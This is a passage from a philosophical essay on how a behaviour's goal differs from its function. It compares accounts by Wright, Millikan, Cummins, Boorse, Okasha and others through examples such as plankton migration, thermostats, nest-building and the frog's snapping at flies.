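Okasha discusses two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for what amounts to an explicit goal. First, the animal's action must depend on whether it currently wants the outcome. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and still presses it after an experimenter has made the food unattractive to it, the rat is acting out of habit. Second, the animal must be sensitive to the connection between action and outcome, so that it can learn when a different action starts to produce the food. Dickinson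 argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without understanding this connection.

Complex behaviour alone is poor evidence of an explicit goal. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. According to experiments that Okasha describes, they choose each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they seem to scan the ground and plan a route.

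Even an implicit goal can be hard to specify. Okasha argues that a process's actual behaviour doesn't settle which of several outcomes is its goal. Experiments can narrow the choice. For example, if a poison threatened an animal's life without affecting the water in its blood, the loop that regulates the water would have nothing to correct, so the loop's implicit goal is the water level rather than survival. This method fails when nobody can change one outcome without changing the other. Okasha thinks it is better to look inside the system than to keep adding hypothetical disturbances.

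### Guidance from outside

According to the field theory of the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, a system has a goal because a larger structure around it, called a *field*, directs it. A sea turtle swimming to the beach where it hatched, for example, follows the Earth's magnetic field. The turtle's brain is essential, but only the field carries information about which way to go. The turtle's behaviour is plastic and persistent because the field reaches everywhere the turtle might wander.

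The theory covers a wide range of systems. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, say that even a watch can have this kind of guidance if it uses signals from a phone to correct itself. Babcock and McShea also count the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field. The mosquitoes weigh roughly 96 million pounds in total at their summer peak, and caribou herds move toward places with fewer of them.

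For the tadpole, the fields are mostly inside the embryo. Cells release molecules that form gradients across many other cells and direct how those cells develop. The gradients are outside each cell but inside the animal. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) uses this as part of a case against Aristotle, who held that people give artefacts their ends from outside while living things have ends of their own. On the field view, artefacts and living things both get their direction from outside.

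Whether the salmon has a goal depends on what it is following. *Field goals* gives the example of a sunflower, whose head would stop turning without sunlight to direct it. A salmon that steers by the smell of its home stream gets no direction if the stream is dry, but one that steers by the Earth's magnetic field can still be guided to the right stretch of coast. The theory therefore links an animal's goal closely to the cue it uses. For *Daphnia* the field would be light, whatever benefit made the migration evolve.

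McShea and Babcock accept that the marble has a goal, but only a minimal one. Gravity directs the marble, which has no further levels of guidance inside it. A dung beetle that keeps a straight course by the Milky Way has many such levels, along with other systems for finding food, avoiding obstacles and regulating its body. They see this continuity as an advantage because it lets researchers study how complex goals developed from simple ones when life began.

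Critics think field theory counts far too many processes as goal-directed. *Living systems are targeted* (García-Valdecasas 2025) distinguishes *terminal* processes, which simply run toward greater disorder, from *targeted* ones, which use that tendency to keep a system away from equilibrium, as living things do. Field theory treats both as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea reply that their concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which scientists use without complaint. Grading goals by complexity doesn't fully answer the objection, because Bedau's waterfall pendulum is far more elaborate than an ordinary pendulum but doesn't seem any closer to having a goal.

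### Goals and self-maintenance

Another group of theories, called organisational accounts, begins with the fact that living things keep rebuilding themselves. The heart, for example, pumps blood to the other organs and depends on them in turn. On these accounts, an organism's most basic goal is to maintain itself.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply this idea to behaviour. They reject the simple claim that a goal is an attractor, because it leaves no room for failure. If wherever a system ends up is its goal, then the ultimate goal of every animal is to die. Instead, they regard goals as temporary attractors that disappear once the animal reaches them or gives up. To be goal-directed, behaviour must meet three requirements:

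- *Initiation:* the goal begins to shape what the animal does.
- *Modulation:* the animal can compensate for disturbances or find another way round an obstacle.
- *Termination:* success leads on to another activity, while failure leads to a better attempt, a different method or a change of goal.

For an animal to have a goal, failure has to make a difference to it. Barandiaran and Rama illustrate this with a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but after a few seconds' delay the infant reaches for A again. The infant's goal is still to find the toy, but the well-practised movement toward A no longer achieves it.

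This account handles missing destinations well. In one of its examples, a bird migrates to a breeding ground where climate change has made survival impossible. The place still attracts the bird because of how the bird's navigation works, and the same could be true of the salmon. The account also allows several goals at once. For example, a person may get a glass in order to have a drink, and have the drink in order to feel at home at a party. The account bases all these goals on how the organism maintains itself now, not on past selection.

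Barandiaran and Rama's account is less useful for the other cases. It concerns behaviour, so it does not directly cover a tadpole's growth. They also think that failure typically has no consequences for a machine, so an ordinary thermostat would have no goal of its own. García-Valdecasas (2021) raises a problem for organisational theories in general. An autocatalytic reaction, which produces substances that speed up the same reaction, meets these theories' definition of a self-producing system but has no goal. Barandiaran and Rama's requirements would probably exclude it, because a reaction doesn't try another method when it fails.

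### Do goal-directed processes have anything in common?

Okasha doubts the usual philosophical assumption that goal-directed processes form a *natural kind*, a group whose members share something important in nature. He gives three reasons. First, biologists in general rarely use the term "goal-directed", though they talk about functions all the time. Second, the processes are very different, so one learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream from knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog. Third, psychological studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

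In his view, either people are projecting goals onto processes that merely remind them of someone pursuing an aim, or those processes have some internal feature in common. He thinks the best candidate for that feature is an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious. For example, the system could compare the represented state with its actual state and act to change the actual state.

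A thermostat's set-point represents an end, at least in a minimal sense. This is how a system can have a goal it cannot reach. If the boiler breaks down, the dial still specifies 21 °C and the contact stays closed. The tadpole fits less well, because its genes would have to represent a frog, and whether genes represent anything is controversial. *Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) describes a model in which coupled molecular processes limit one another in ways that could represent an end. If the model is right, representation could be much older than brains.

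Okasha's second reason is weaker for control systems than for goal-directed processes in general, because understanding one control system often helps us understand another, as with the target-seeking machine and the patient's swinging hand. Control systems may be a useful category even if tadpoles and people writing articles don't belong in it.

Nahas and Sachs suggest that some of the rival accounts are answers to different questions. A biologist may want a concept that helps explain how organisms develop and evolve, while a philosopher may want to know how minds fit into the natural world, and one account need not serve both purposes.

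### Which accounts depend on history

Larry Wright, who introduced the plankton example, also proposed that behaviour is directed toward an outcome if it occurs because it tends to produce that outcome. On this account, a behaviour's goal can depend on its evolutionary history. *Daphnia* migrate partly because migrating saved their ancestors from fish, so safety from fish could be a goal of the behaviour as well as its function. One objection in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) is that his analysis cannot account for some behaviour directed toward impossible goals.

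Most of the other accounts can identify a goal without knowing why the behaviour evolved or what somebody designed it for.

| Account | Marble | Salmon with no stream | Tadpole | Needs selection or design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems view (Nagel) | Goal, unless orthogonality excludes it | Hard to explain by feedback alone | Goal | No |
| Program view (Mayr) | No goal | Goal | Goal | Yes, an evolved program |
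| Intentional view (Woodfield) | No goal | Goal, if the fish has a state like wanting | Doubtful | No |
| Value condition (Bedau) | No goal unless something benefits | Value alone does not decide | Can have a goal | Sometimes, for artefacts |
| Field view (McShea and Babcock) | Minimal goal | Goal while a field directs the fish | Goal | No |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Rama) | No goal | Goal | Not covered | No |
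| Inner representation (Okasha) | No goal | Goal, if the fish represents the stream | Only if genes represent the frog | Depends on the theory of representation |

The last entry matters because something has to determine which outcome an inner state represents. Barandiaran and Rama describe classical *teleosemantics*, which explains what a state represents by what selection favoured it for. On this theory, an inner state in *Daphnia* that responds to light might represent safety from fish. The migration's goal would then be the same as its function, even though the animals in the tank followed the lamp when there were no fish to escape.

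## How to find out what a behaviour is for

Disturbing a thermostat shows what it holds steady, but not why someone installed it. To find out what something is for, one has to distinguish its function from its other effects. A heart pumps blood, makes thumping sounds and sends pressure waves through the arteries. Only the pumping is its function, although the sounds can also be useful, for example in diagnosing disease.

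Philosophers want a theory of function to separate functions from lucky accidents like this. Most also want it to allow for malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump is malfunctioning, because it is still for pumping, but a wooden spoon that can't pump is not. Theories of function differ on which facts determine a thing's function, and therefore on what evidence would settle a dispute about it.

### Wright's formula

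Larry Wright's 1973 proposal has two conditions. The function of X is Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the blood circulates because the heart is there. The thumping also happens because the heart is there, but it isn't why animals have hearts, so it isn't the heart's function. The same reasoning applies to artefacts, since a car has windscreen wipers because they clear away water. To check a claim about a thing's function, one would find out why the thing is there.

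Critics soon found things that meet both conditions but don't seem to have a function. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson describes two examples from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. In one, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping chemical knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, and it knocks them out because it is there, but knocking people out is hardly its function. In the other example, obesity can make a person less active, which keeps the person obese. Mark Bedau's example is a stick that drifts against a rock in a stream and is held there by backwash that the stick creates.

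Bedau thinks the problem is that being pinned to the rock isn't good for anything. But being beneficial isn't enough to make an effect a function, because the sounds of the heart are sometimes beneficial and making them isn't the heart's function. Most philosophers have preferred to add a requirement about natural selection.

### Selected effects

On selected-effects accounts, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, while a louder heart gave no such advantage. A leak that knocks out scientists has no function on these accounts, because it did not outcompete other leaks by knocking out more scientists.

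To support a claim like this directly, a biologist would have to show that the trait is heritable, that it used to vary, and that ancestors with the trait reproduced more because of the effect in question, all of which is hard to do. The copepods in Loch Fyne stopped gathering at the surface by day when the herring came back. This is evidence of how fish affect copepods now, and only indirectly of how fish affected the copepods' ancestors.

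The evidence needed to show that a trait has a function also depends on which version of the etiological theory is used. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. In an example that Garson uses, a gene variant spreads by chance until every member of a small population has it, and then the environment changes so that none of them could survive without it. The variant has no function on the strong version, because there were no rivals for selection to remove, but it does on the weak version, because it helped its bearers to reproduce. A biologist who accepts the weak version therefore doesn't need evidence of past rivals.

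Functions can also change over time. Plants of the genus *Dalechampia* probably first secreted resin as a defence against herbivores, and later as a reward for pollinators. Many philosophers therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for. Paul Griffiths proposed a period long enough that a useless trait would have begun to waste away, given the mutation rate and population size. Biologists can therefore check whether a trait has wasted away. The eye of one cave fish has shrunk to a rudimentary cyst, so it has probably been useless for a long time.

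Selection can be hard to summarise even when its history is known. Some traits help their bearers when rare and harm them when common. Christie and colleagues (2022) argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such complications are widespread and leave few interesting cases where selected-effects accounts apply. Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if evolution usually leads to a stable equilibrium.

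A more basic objection is that William Harvey identified the heart's function in 1628, long before anybody knew about natural selection. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, answers that her definition is a theory of what functions are, just as "water is H₂O" is a theory of what water is, and not a description of what people have in mind when they use the word. Roughly, something has a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and exists partly because they did. This definition allows for malfunction, since a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping if it is descended from hearts that pumped.

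Suppose scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would pump, but Millikan accepts that pumping would not be its function, because the heart would have no history. Most people would probably disagree, and Millikan compares them to someone who mistakes fool's gold for gold. She argues that in the real world nothing so well engineered arises without the right history, so a thing's present properties are a reliable sign that it has a function, much as red litmus paper is a sign of acid.

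Inferring that selection shaped a trait for what it now does well is reasonable for whole organs but less so for particular effects. Sea turtles are good at digging holes for their eggs with their flippers, but selection probably didn't shape the flippers for digging. Present performance shows that an effect is useful, not that selection favoured the trait for it. Many biologists are content to show usefulness. The animal behaviour researcher Niko Tinbergen, for example, used "function" for a behaviour's survival value and treated its evolution as a separate question.

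### What the designer had in mind

The best evidence of what an artefact is for is often a record of what its designer intended, such as a drawing, a patent or a set of instructions. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, uses the example of a sundial's gnomon, the part that casts the shadow. Somebody put it there because they believed its shadow would show the time, and this explains why the gnomon is there even if the belief was false. In the same way, a can opener too defective to open any can is still for opening cans. Taken literally, Wright's formula gets this wrong, because it requires a thing to actually do what it is for.

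An object's function can depend on its users as well as its designers. Cummins imagines a sundial that came about by accident. When an old building collapsed, a fragment of stone lodged in a mosaic of the zodiac, and local people have been telling the time by it for centuries. Showing the time is now its function, but this doesn't explain how the stone got there. An investigator would have to watch the people who use it, because there was no designer to leave a record.

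Some philosophers have tried to treat design as a kind of selection. William Wimsatt suggested that designers try out variations in their minds and keep the best one. But he allowed that an all-knowing designer might not need to consider alternatives and would still be acting for a purpose. In Millikan's theory, a thing can derive its function from whatever produced it, so a new invention can get its function from the inventor's intention, which has a function of its own.

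### Causal roles

Cummins thought that a part's function helps to explain what the system containing it can do. For example, many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small compartment that expels excess water, and its function explains how the organism gets rid of that water. Outside artefacts, he thought, a function does not explain why a part is there. Explaining the presence of hearts by citing circulation would be like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow.

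One way to investigate a part's causal role is to remove it and see what the system can no longer do, but the result is easy to misread. As Cummins points out, people can normally manage without their left kidney because the right one removes enough waste by itself. The left kidney still has the function of removing waste. Even a removal that makes a difference is not conclusive, since taking out a thermostat's strip and cutting the wire to the boiler may both leave a house cold. The investigator also has to trace what the part does when it is in place.

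Critics usually complain that this account allows too many functions. It would give clouds the function of making rain, at least in an explanation of how the soil stays moist. Cummins himself noted that a beating heart makes noise in the circulatory system, which is surely not its function. He answered that a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity, and the investigator chooses which capacity to analyse. Millikan separates two uses of the word "function", so that clouds can *function as* rain producers even though making rain is not their purpose.

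Malfunction is also a problem for Cummins, because on his account a part that can't do something doesn't have the function of doing it. But his approach works well when a part's history can't be known. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued that palaeontologists generally can't find out what selection pressures acted on extinct animals, and so have to work out the causal roles of fossil parts.

### Parts that maintain the whole

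Organisational accounts are narrower. They base both functions and goals on self-maintenance. A part has a function if what it does helps to maintain the organism, and the organism in turn maintains the part. A physiologist could show that a living animal's heart meets both conditions without knowing anything about the animal's ancestors.

Reproductive functions are harder for organisational accounts to cover, because sperm and eggs help to produce offspring but do little to maintain the parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that these accounts can cover such functions only by looking across several generations. A part would then exist because of what earlier parts did, and the account would have the same structure as Wright's.

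### Contribution to a goal

Tugby thinks that selected-effects accounts are too narrow to cover every function and that Cummins's account is too broad. He defends a third approach, which Ernest Nagel and Boorse developed in the 1970s. On this view, an effect is a function only if it contributes to a goal. In Boorse's version, X is performing the function Z at a given time if X is then doing Z and doing so contributes causally to a goal of some goal-directed system. Genes that cause cancer therefore don't have the function of damaging the body, because the damage works against the body's goals.

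Something can perform a function once without having that function. A pocketbook can protect a soldier by stopping a bullet, but protecting soldiers is not what pocketbooks in general are for. For organisms, Boorse defined a part's normal function as the contribution to survival and reproduction that is statistically typical among members of the same species, sex and age group. To settle a claim about a part's function, one would need to establish the system's goal and then find out how regularly the part contributes to it.

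The simple statistical test gives some wrong answers. Garson notes Millikan's point that hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, although that is plainly what sperm are for. If the whole Earth went dark for two days, eyes would still be for seeing. Boorse handles cases like the blackout by collecting statistics over a longer period, perhaps as much as a thousand years, which brings some history back into the account. He also accepts that noses have acquired the function of supporting glasses.

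Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, name four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. They define a function as a regular contribution to these goals by a type of trait, at an appropriate rate and in appropriate conditions. If a headache sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, it saves their life, but this is not a function of headaches because they don't do it regularly. Slow digestion during hard exercise is not a malfunction, because the muscles need the blood more. On this definition, a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest an unfamiliar sugar has a function immediately, whereas on selected-effects accounts it would have no function until selection had acted on it.

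This approach is narrower than Cummins's, but how much narrower depends on what counts as a goal. Tugby suggests that the water cycle may be goal-directed. If so, making rain could be a function of clouds under this approach.

### A thermostat's sensor

The accounts mostly agree about a working thermostat but disagree about one that is broken, for example because its metal strip has corroded too badly to bend.

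| Account | Is the working strip for gauging temperature? | What to find out | And once it has corroded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's formula | Yes | Why the strip is in the thermostat | Strictly no, since it no longer gauges anything |
| Selected effects (Millikan's version) | Yes | Whether it is a copy of strips that worked, or the product of a maker's intention | Yes, but it malfunctions |
| Designer's intention | Yes | What the drawings and instructions specify | Yes, but it malfunctions |
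| Causal role (Cummins) | Yes, in an explanation of how the thermostat regulates heating | What the strip does when the temperature changes | No |
| Organisational | No | Whether the thermostat maintains its own strip | No |
| Goal contribution (Boorse) | Yes | Whether gauging temperature helps the system reach its goal | Yes, if strips of this type normally do so |

The organisational account gives the odd answer because it is a theory about living things. A thermostat doesn't repair or replace its strip.

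Different accounts of function can serve different purposes. Garson distinguishes two questions that biologists ask, "why is it there?" and "what does it do?" Evidence about ancestry and design records help answer the first, and experiments on working parts help answer the second. Comparing a behaviour's goal with the reason the behaviour exists requires an answer to the first question. Experiments help with that only if the behaviour's current effect is probably the one it was selected or designed for.

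### Can functions differ from goals if they depend on them?

The goal-contribution account seems to allow little difference between a behaviour's goal and its function. If a function is a contribution to a goal, a behaviour that achieves its goal seems to have fulfilled its function too.

This would follow if only one goal were involved, but control systems are often parts of larger systems with goals of their own. Tugby describes a hierarchy that runs from genes and cells up to organs and the whole organism. When a subsystem reaches its goal, it typically contributes to the goal of the system above it, and that contribution is its function there. But a subsystem can sometimes reach its own goal without helping the larger system.

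For example, when the thermostat had a lamp beside it, its sensor stayed near the set-point while the room went cold. The strip was still contributing to the loop's goal, but the household bought the thermostat to keep the room warm. Relative to that goal, the function of the heating behaviour is to warm the room, and the behaviour was failing to do that.

In general, a control loop holds some variable V steady, which usually brings about an effect E, and E contributes to a goal of the larger system that contains the loop. The immediate goal of the loop's behaviour is a steady V, while its function in the larger system is E. The behaviour can achieve its goal without serving its function whenever V can stay steady without E. For *Daphnia*, V is the light around the animal, E is staying out of sight of fish, and the larger goal is to survive and reproduce. In the tank, the animals kept the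 light around them steady with no fish to hide from.

The same applies to parts. The animal's light-sensitive organs have a function within the loop because they help keep the light constant. They also have a function in the whole animal, which is to help it avoid fish. If fish find the animal even though the organs work perfectly, the organs have performed only the first function.

A function claim of this kind is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system. Boorse's example is a bird that eats insects, which contributes to the bird's survival, and arguably also to that of its species and its genes, and to the balance of the insect population. Someone could always describe the migration of *Daphnia* only in relation to the loop, and its function would then be the same as its goal, to keep the light constant. That description would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the animal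 has the loop.

On this account, as Tugby notes, a goal at the top of the hierarchy may have no function, because there may be no larger system for it to serve. For organisms, Boorse and Tugby put biological fitness at the top, meaning survival and perhaps reproduction. It is debatable whether fitness is a goal in the same sense as a steady temperature. Animals compensate for many threats to their lives, but through many separate loops, none of which needs to sense survival itself. Dong and Piccinini partly avoid this difficulty. They define biological goals as what populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing, whereas Boorse defined them through goal-directed systems. No single behaviour has to restore such a goal when something disturbs it, so a behaviour's function can more easily differ from its immediate goal.

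Selected-effects accounts reach the same conclusion more directly, because they don't define functions in terms of goals in the first place.

### Where organisms and artefacts differ

An artefact gets its function from outside. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, draws on an old distinction between *extrinsic* purpose, which a knife gets from its maker or user, and *intrinsic* purpose, which an organism has through its own activity in growing, surviving and reproducing. A thermostat holds the temperature steady by itself, but its function comes from a larger goal held by the people in the house.

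An artefact's function can change quickly. If the owner of an old thermostat starts using it as a doorstop, it immediately has a new function, whatever the design records specify. Different accounts of function can also give different answers about the same artefact. A thermostat in an abandoned house still has the function its designer intended, but it no longer contributes to anyone's comfort.

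Failure also has different consequences for artefacts and animals. A cold room doesn't harm the thermostat, and nothing changes unless somebody notices and moves the lamp. When a *Daphnia* keeps to its preferred light but a fish eats it anyway, its control loop is lost too. If animals with slightly different loops survive more often, later generations will inherit those loops instead. In this way, selection can keep an animal's goals roughly in line with their functions, whereas designers and users have to do this for artefacts.

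Nahas draws the stronger conclusion that a goal must belong to an agent. On this view, the thermostat's goal, like its function, comes from people, and the cold room is a failure to achieve what they wanted. But on the systems view, the thermostat can have a goal of its own. For comparing goals with functions, the disagreement is partly about words, because on either view what the thermostat holds steady can differ from what people wanted.

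The distinction between natural and artificial functions doesn't always match the one between living and non-living things. Garson notes that breeding and genetic engineering can give organisms artificial functions. A dairy cow's udder has the function of feeding calves because of natural selection, and also that of supplying people with milk because breeders wanted it to.

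## How to judge whether goal and function really differ

A behaviour's goal and function don't necessarily differ just because an experimenter finds that it restores one outcome and a biologist finds that selection favoured it for another. The two findings may describe the same outcome in different words, two steps in one process, or the interests of two different organisms.

### Five possible relations

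- *The goal and the function are the same.* Okasha describes studies of the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young. The display varies with the predator's position and movements. Its goal seems to be to lead the predator away from the young, and that is also what the display is for.
- *The function is a consequence of the goal.* Apart from the plankton, Wright's examples included nest-making and copulation. A bird that is making a nest works toward a finished nest, and the function is to protect the eggs and chicks. Animals that copulate have copulation as their goal, and its function is to produce offspring.
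- *The function merely accompanies the goal.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes an imaginary species, the kimu, invented by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. The goal of the climb is to see red, and its function is to avoid snorf.
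- *There is a goal but no function.* In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man called John wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. His ability to form desires presumably has a function, but neither selection nor learning ever favoured burying phones.
- *There is a function but no goal.* Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe a reflex as an adaptation for protecting the eye. A reflex can do this without pursuing anything, as Wright's example of blinking showed.

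Most of the disagreement is about nests and copulation, where the function is a consequence of the goal.

### Okasha's objection

Okasha accepts that a function can merely correlate with the goal, but he doubts that the two really differ when one leads to the other.

1. The bird's behaviour produces a nest, and the nest protects the eggs.
2. Protecting the eggs increases the number of surviving offspring, so it could be the function of the behaviour.
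3. The behaviour protects the eggs only by producing a nest. If selection favoured it for protecting eggs, selection also favoured it for producing nests.
4. Producing a nest could therefore be the function too.
5. Biologists who call one of these effects "the" function are deciding, partly by convention, how to divide up a causal chain.
6. They could always choose the nest, and then the function would be the same as the goal.

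The third step is plausible. The philosopher Karen Neander gives the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. They are then better fed, resist disease better and leave more offspring. All these effects helped the altered haemoglobin to spread, so selection favoured it for all of them.

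The argument doesn't apply to the kimu. Selection favoured kimu that went looking for red, but seeing red did nothing to keep them safe, because they would have been just as safe on the hill with their eyes shut.

### Is the choice of link only a convention?

Whether a goal contributes to a benefit or only accompanies it is a question of fact. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober used to illustrate this. It is a cylinder with three levels, and the holes between the levels get smaller toward the bottom. Someone puts in small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones, and shakes it. Every ball that reaches the bottom is both small and red, so there has been selection *of* red balls. But there has been selection *for* small size only, because their size let them through. Sober (2008)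 discusses a similar toy with marbles and argues that this difference is real even if two properties always occur together, because only one of them is a cause.

Sober's distinction separates the kimu from the bird, but we can't use it to choose between the nest and the safe eggs, since both are causes of the bird's success. Neander noticed a further asymmetry, which she used in a theory of perception: selection can favour one effect because it is a means to another. It favoured making nests because nests protect eggs, not the other way round. The order of these effects, from means to end, is therefore also a fact about the world.

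One might use this order to identify a single function. If nests had not protected eggs but holes in the ground had, selection would have favoured digging, so the real function of making nests seems to be to protect eggs. Artiga reports an objection by Goode and Griffiths that the same reasoning applies to protecting eggs. If protecting eggs had not increased fitness, selection would have favoured something else that did. Every behaviour would then have the same function, to increase fitness, and nobody would learn anything from being told a behaviour's function. Artiga thinks both sides of this dispute misapply Sober's distinction.

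A better place to stop is the effect that a behaviour produces "on its own". Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, attributes this idea to David Papineau, who calls such an effect a specific function. Making a nest provides a safe place for eggs by itself, whereas raising chicks to adulthood also depends on finding food for them and much else. The rule isn't precise. Bergman doubts, for example, that it can explain why a frog's specific function is to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous flying insects. So convention plays some part in deciding where to stop, but much less than it would if the links had no order.

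### When the last link breaks

A nest and safe eggs are different outcomes, even if Okasha is right that one can always call the nest the function. If a snake takes the eggs from a well-built nest, the bird has achieved its goal without the benefit that explains why birds make nests. Someone who says the function is only to produce a nest would have to say that the behaviour succeeded completely, and would need another word for what went wrong.

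The plankton example shows why it is useful to ask whether one outcome can occur without the other. Okasha treats avoiding predators as a correlate of light intensity, but dim light is at least partly a cause of the animals' safety, so his own objection applies to his example. Still, the animals can be in dim light and get eaten, so being in dim light and avoiding predators are different outcomes whether the case counts as a causal chain or a correlation.

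By this standard, goals and functions differ very often, because almost every causal link sometimes fails. Knowing how often the link fails is therefore more informative than knowing that it can. If snakes rob two in every hundred finished nests, a biologist can usually treat making a nest and protecting eggs as the same thing. But if they rob sixty, estimating the number of surviving chicks from the number of finished nests would be a serious mistake.

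### The frog and the fly

The same difficulty arises in the philosophy of mind, over what a brain state represents. The leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*, shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. In its natural surroundings these are often flies, which are food. Some state in the frog's brain connects seeing the object with snapping at it. That state could represent a small, dark, moving thing, a fly, or food.

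The simplest version of teleosemantics bases what a state represents on past selection. Bergman argues that it supports all three answers, because the frog detects small dark things in order to detect flies, and flies in order to detect food. Fred Dretske had found a similar problem in ocean bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. If selection favoured the magnets for indicating low oxygen, it also favoured them for indicating magnetic north, because they indicate low oxygen by indicating north. This reasoning is essentially the third step of Okasha's argument.

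Ruth Millikan's theory implies that the frog's state represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it caught something nutritious. Critics answer that snapping also helped only if the fly was free of infection and no crow was nearby to eat the frog, so by the same reasoning the state should represent these conditions too. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so producing a state with such a specific meaning can't be their function.

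Neander holds that the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. The frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Her critics ask why the state shouldn't then represent the pattern of light on the retina, which is an even more immediate cause. She answers that the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. Several philosophers doubt this answer.

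Bergman explains that each side's interpretation has a different advantage. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times, 95 of them at small, dark, moving things, and 70 of those things are edible. The frog's state is correct 95 times if it represents a small, dark, moving thing. If it represents food, it is correct only 70 times, but the frog gets a meal each time it is correct.

Bergman thinks there is no single right answer. He compares the frog's state to vague words, which are meaningful even though their meaning is partly indeterminate. His main argument is that philosophers can't agree on what a successful theory should say about the frog, and that indeterminate content best explains why. Their disagreement is suggestive but not very strong evidence, because philosophers also disagree about questions that do have answers. Others worry that if the content of a frog's state is indeterminate, the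 content of human thoughts will be too. Bergman replies that human beliefs get more definite content from their role in inference.

Comparing the goal of a frog's snapping with its function is easier than saying what the frog's brain state represents, because the goal and the function can be different. A frog will snap at a pellet, so the goal of snapping is to catch a small, dark, moving thing, while its function is to get food. Millikan and Neander could agree on both points. Their disagreement about what the brain state represents matters here only if the goal depends on that representation, as it does on some accounts.

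In that case, Millikan's theory would make safety the goal of the kimu's climb, because it implies that their inner state represents a place without snorf. Pietroski objected that if somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the crowd. Another philosopher, Carolyn Price, defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Even if it is, someone who relied on it would wrongly predict that the kimu would avoid the flag.

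### Mismatched comparisons

Some apparent differences arise because an investigator takes the goal from one thing and the function from another.

One common mistake is to compare the goal of a whole organism with the function of one of its parts. Okasha describes male fruit flies with a variant X chromosome whose "sperm killer" genes prevent them from producing sperm that carry a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than normal males. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, not the fly. Reproduction is the fly's goal, but the function belongs to a trait that serves one of its chromosomes, so the example does not show that the goal and function of the same system differ. To find out whether the goal and function of the fly's mating behaviour differ, one would have to ask why selection favoured mating.

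Another mistake is to compare a present goal with a function that no longer exists. The forelimbs of penguins' distant ancestors evolved for flying, but flight is no longer the function of a penguin's flippers, so a penguin that uses them to swim isn't failing to do what they are for. Sterelny and Griffiths note that the human appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that digest cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. They call it an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. A behaviour that has outlasted its original benefit, and hasn't been selected for another, has a goal but no current function.

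One can also confuse the interests of two parties. The parasitic fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which has to happen for the fluke to complete its life cycle. The climb serves the fluke very well, and seems to have gone badly wrong only if one assumes that it is for the ant's benefit.

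With artefacts, the two parties are often the designer and the user. Suppose a landlord installs a thermostat that won't heat a flat above 18 °C, to save fuel, but the tenants want 21 °C. The thermostat does what the landlord installed it to do, so if the tenants complain that it doesn't do its job, the conflict is between them and the landlord.

### Are goals simply functions?

If a goal is a function by definition, the two can never differ. Sileno (2024) takes a view of this kind in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, a paper about computing and law. He says that, seen ecologically, an entity's goal is its function in its environmental niche. He reasons that control systems, unlike agents, don't generate their own goals. A designer builds the goals in, or a process of adaptation such as evolution selects them.

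Sileno is right about where a control system's goals come from, but a designer who wants a warm room can build a device that regulates the temperature of a metal strip, and selection can produce a similar mismatch. Sileno also says that what matters in control is a reference, a target that the system is set to reach or avoid. An experimenter can discover that target by disturbing the system, without knowing anything about its niche. His account therefore contains two things that can differ, though he calls only one of them a "goal".

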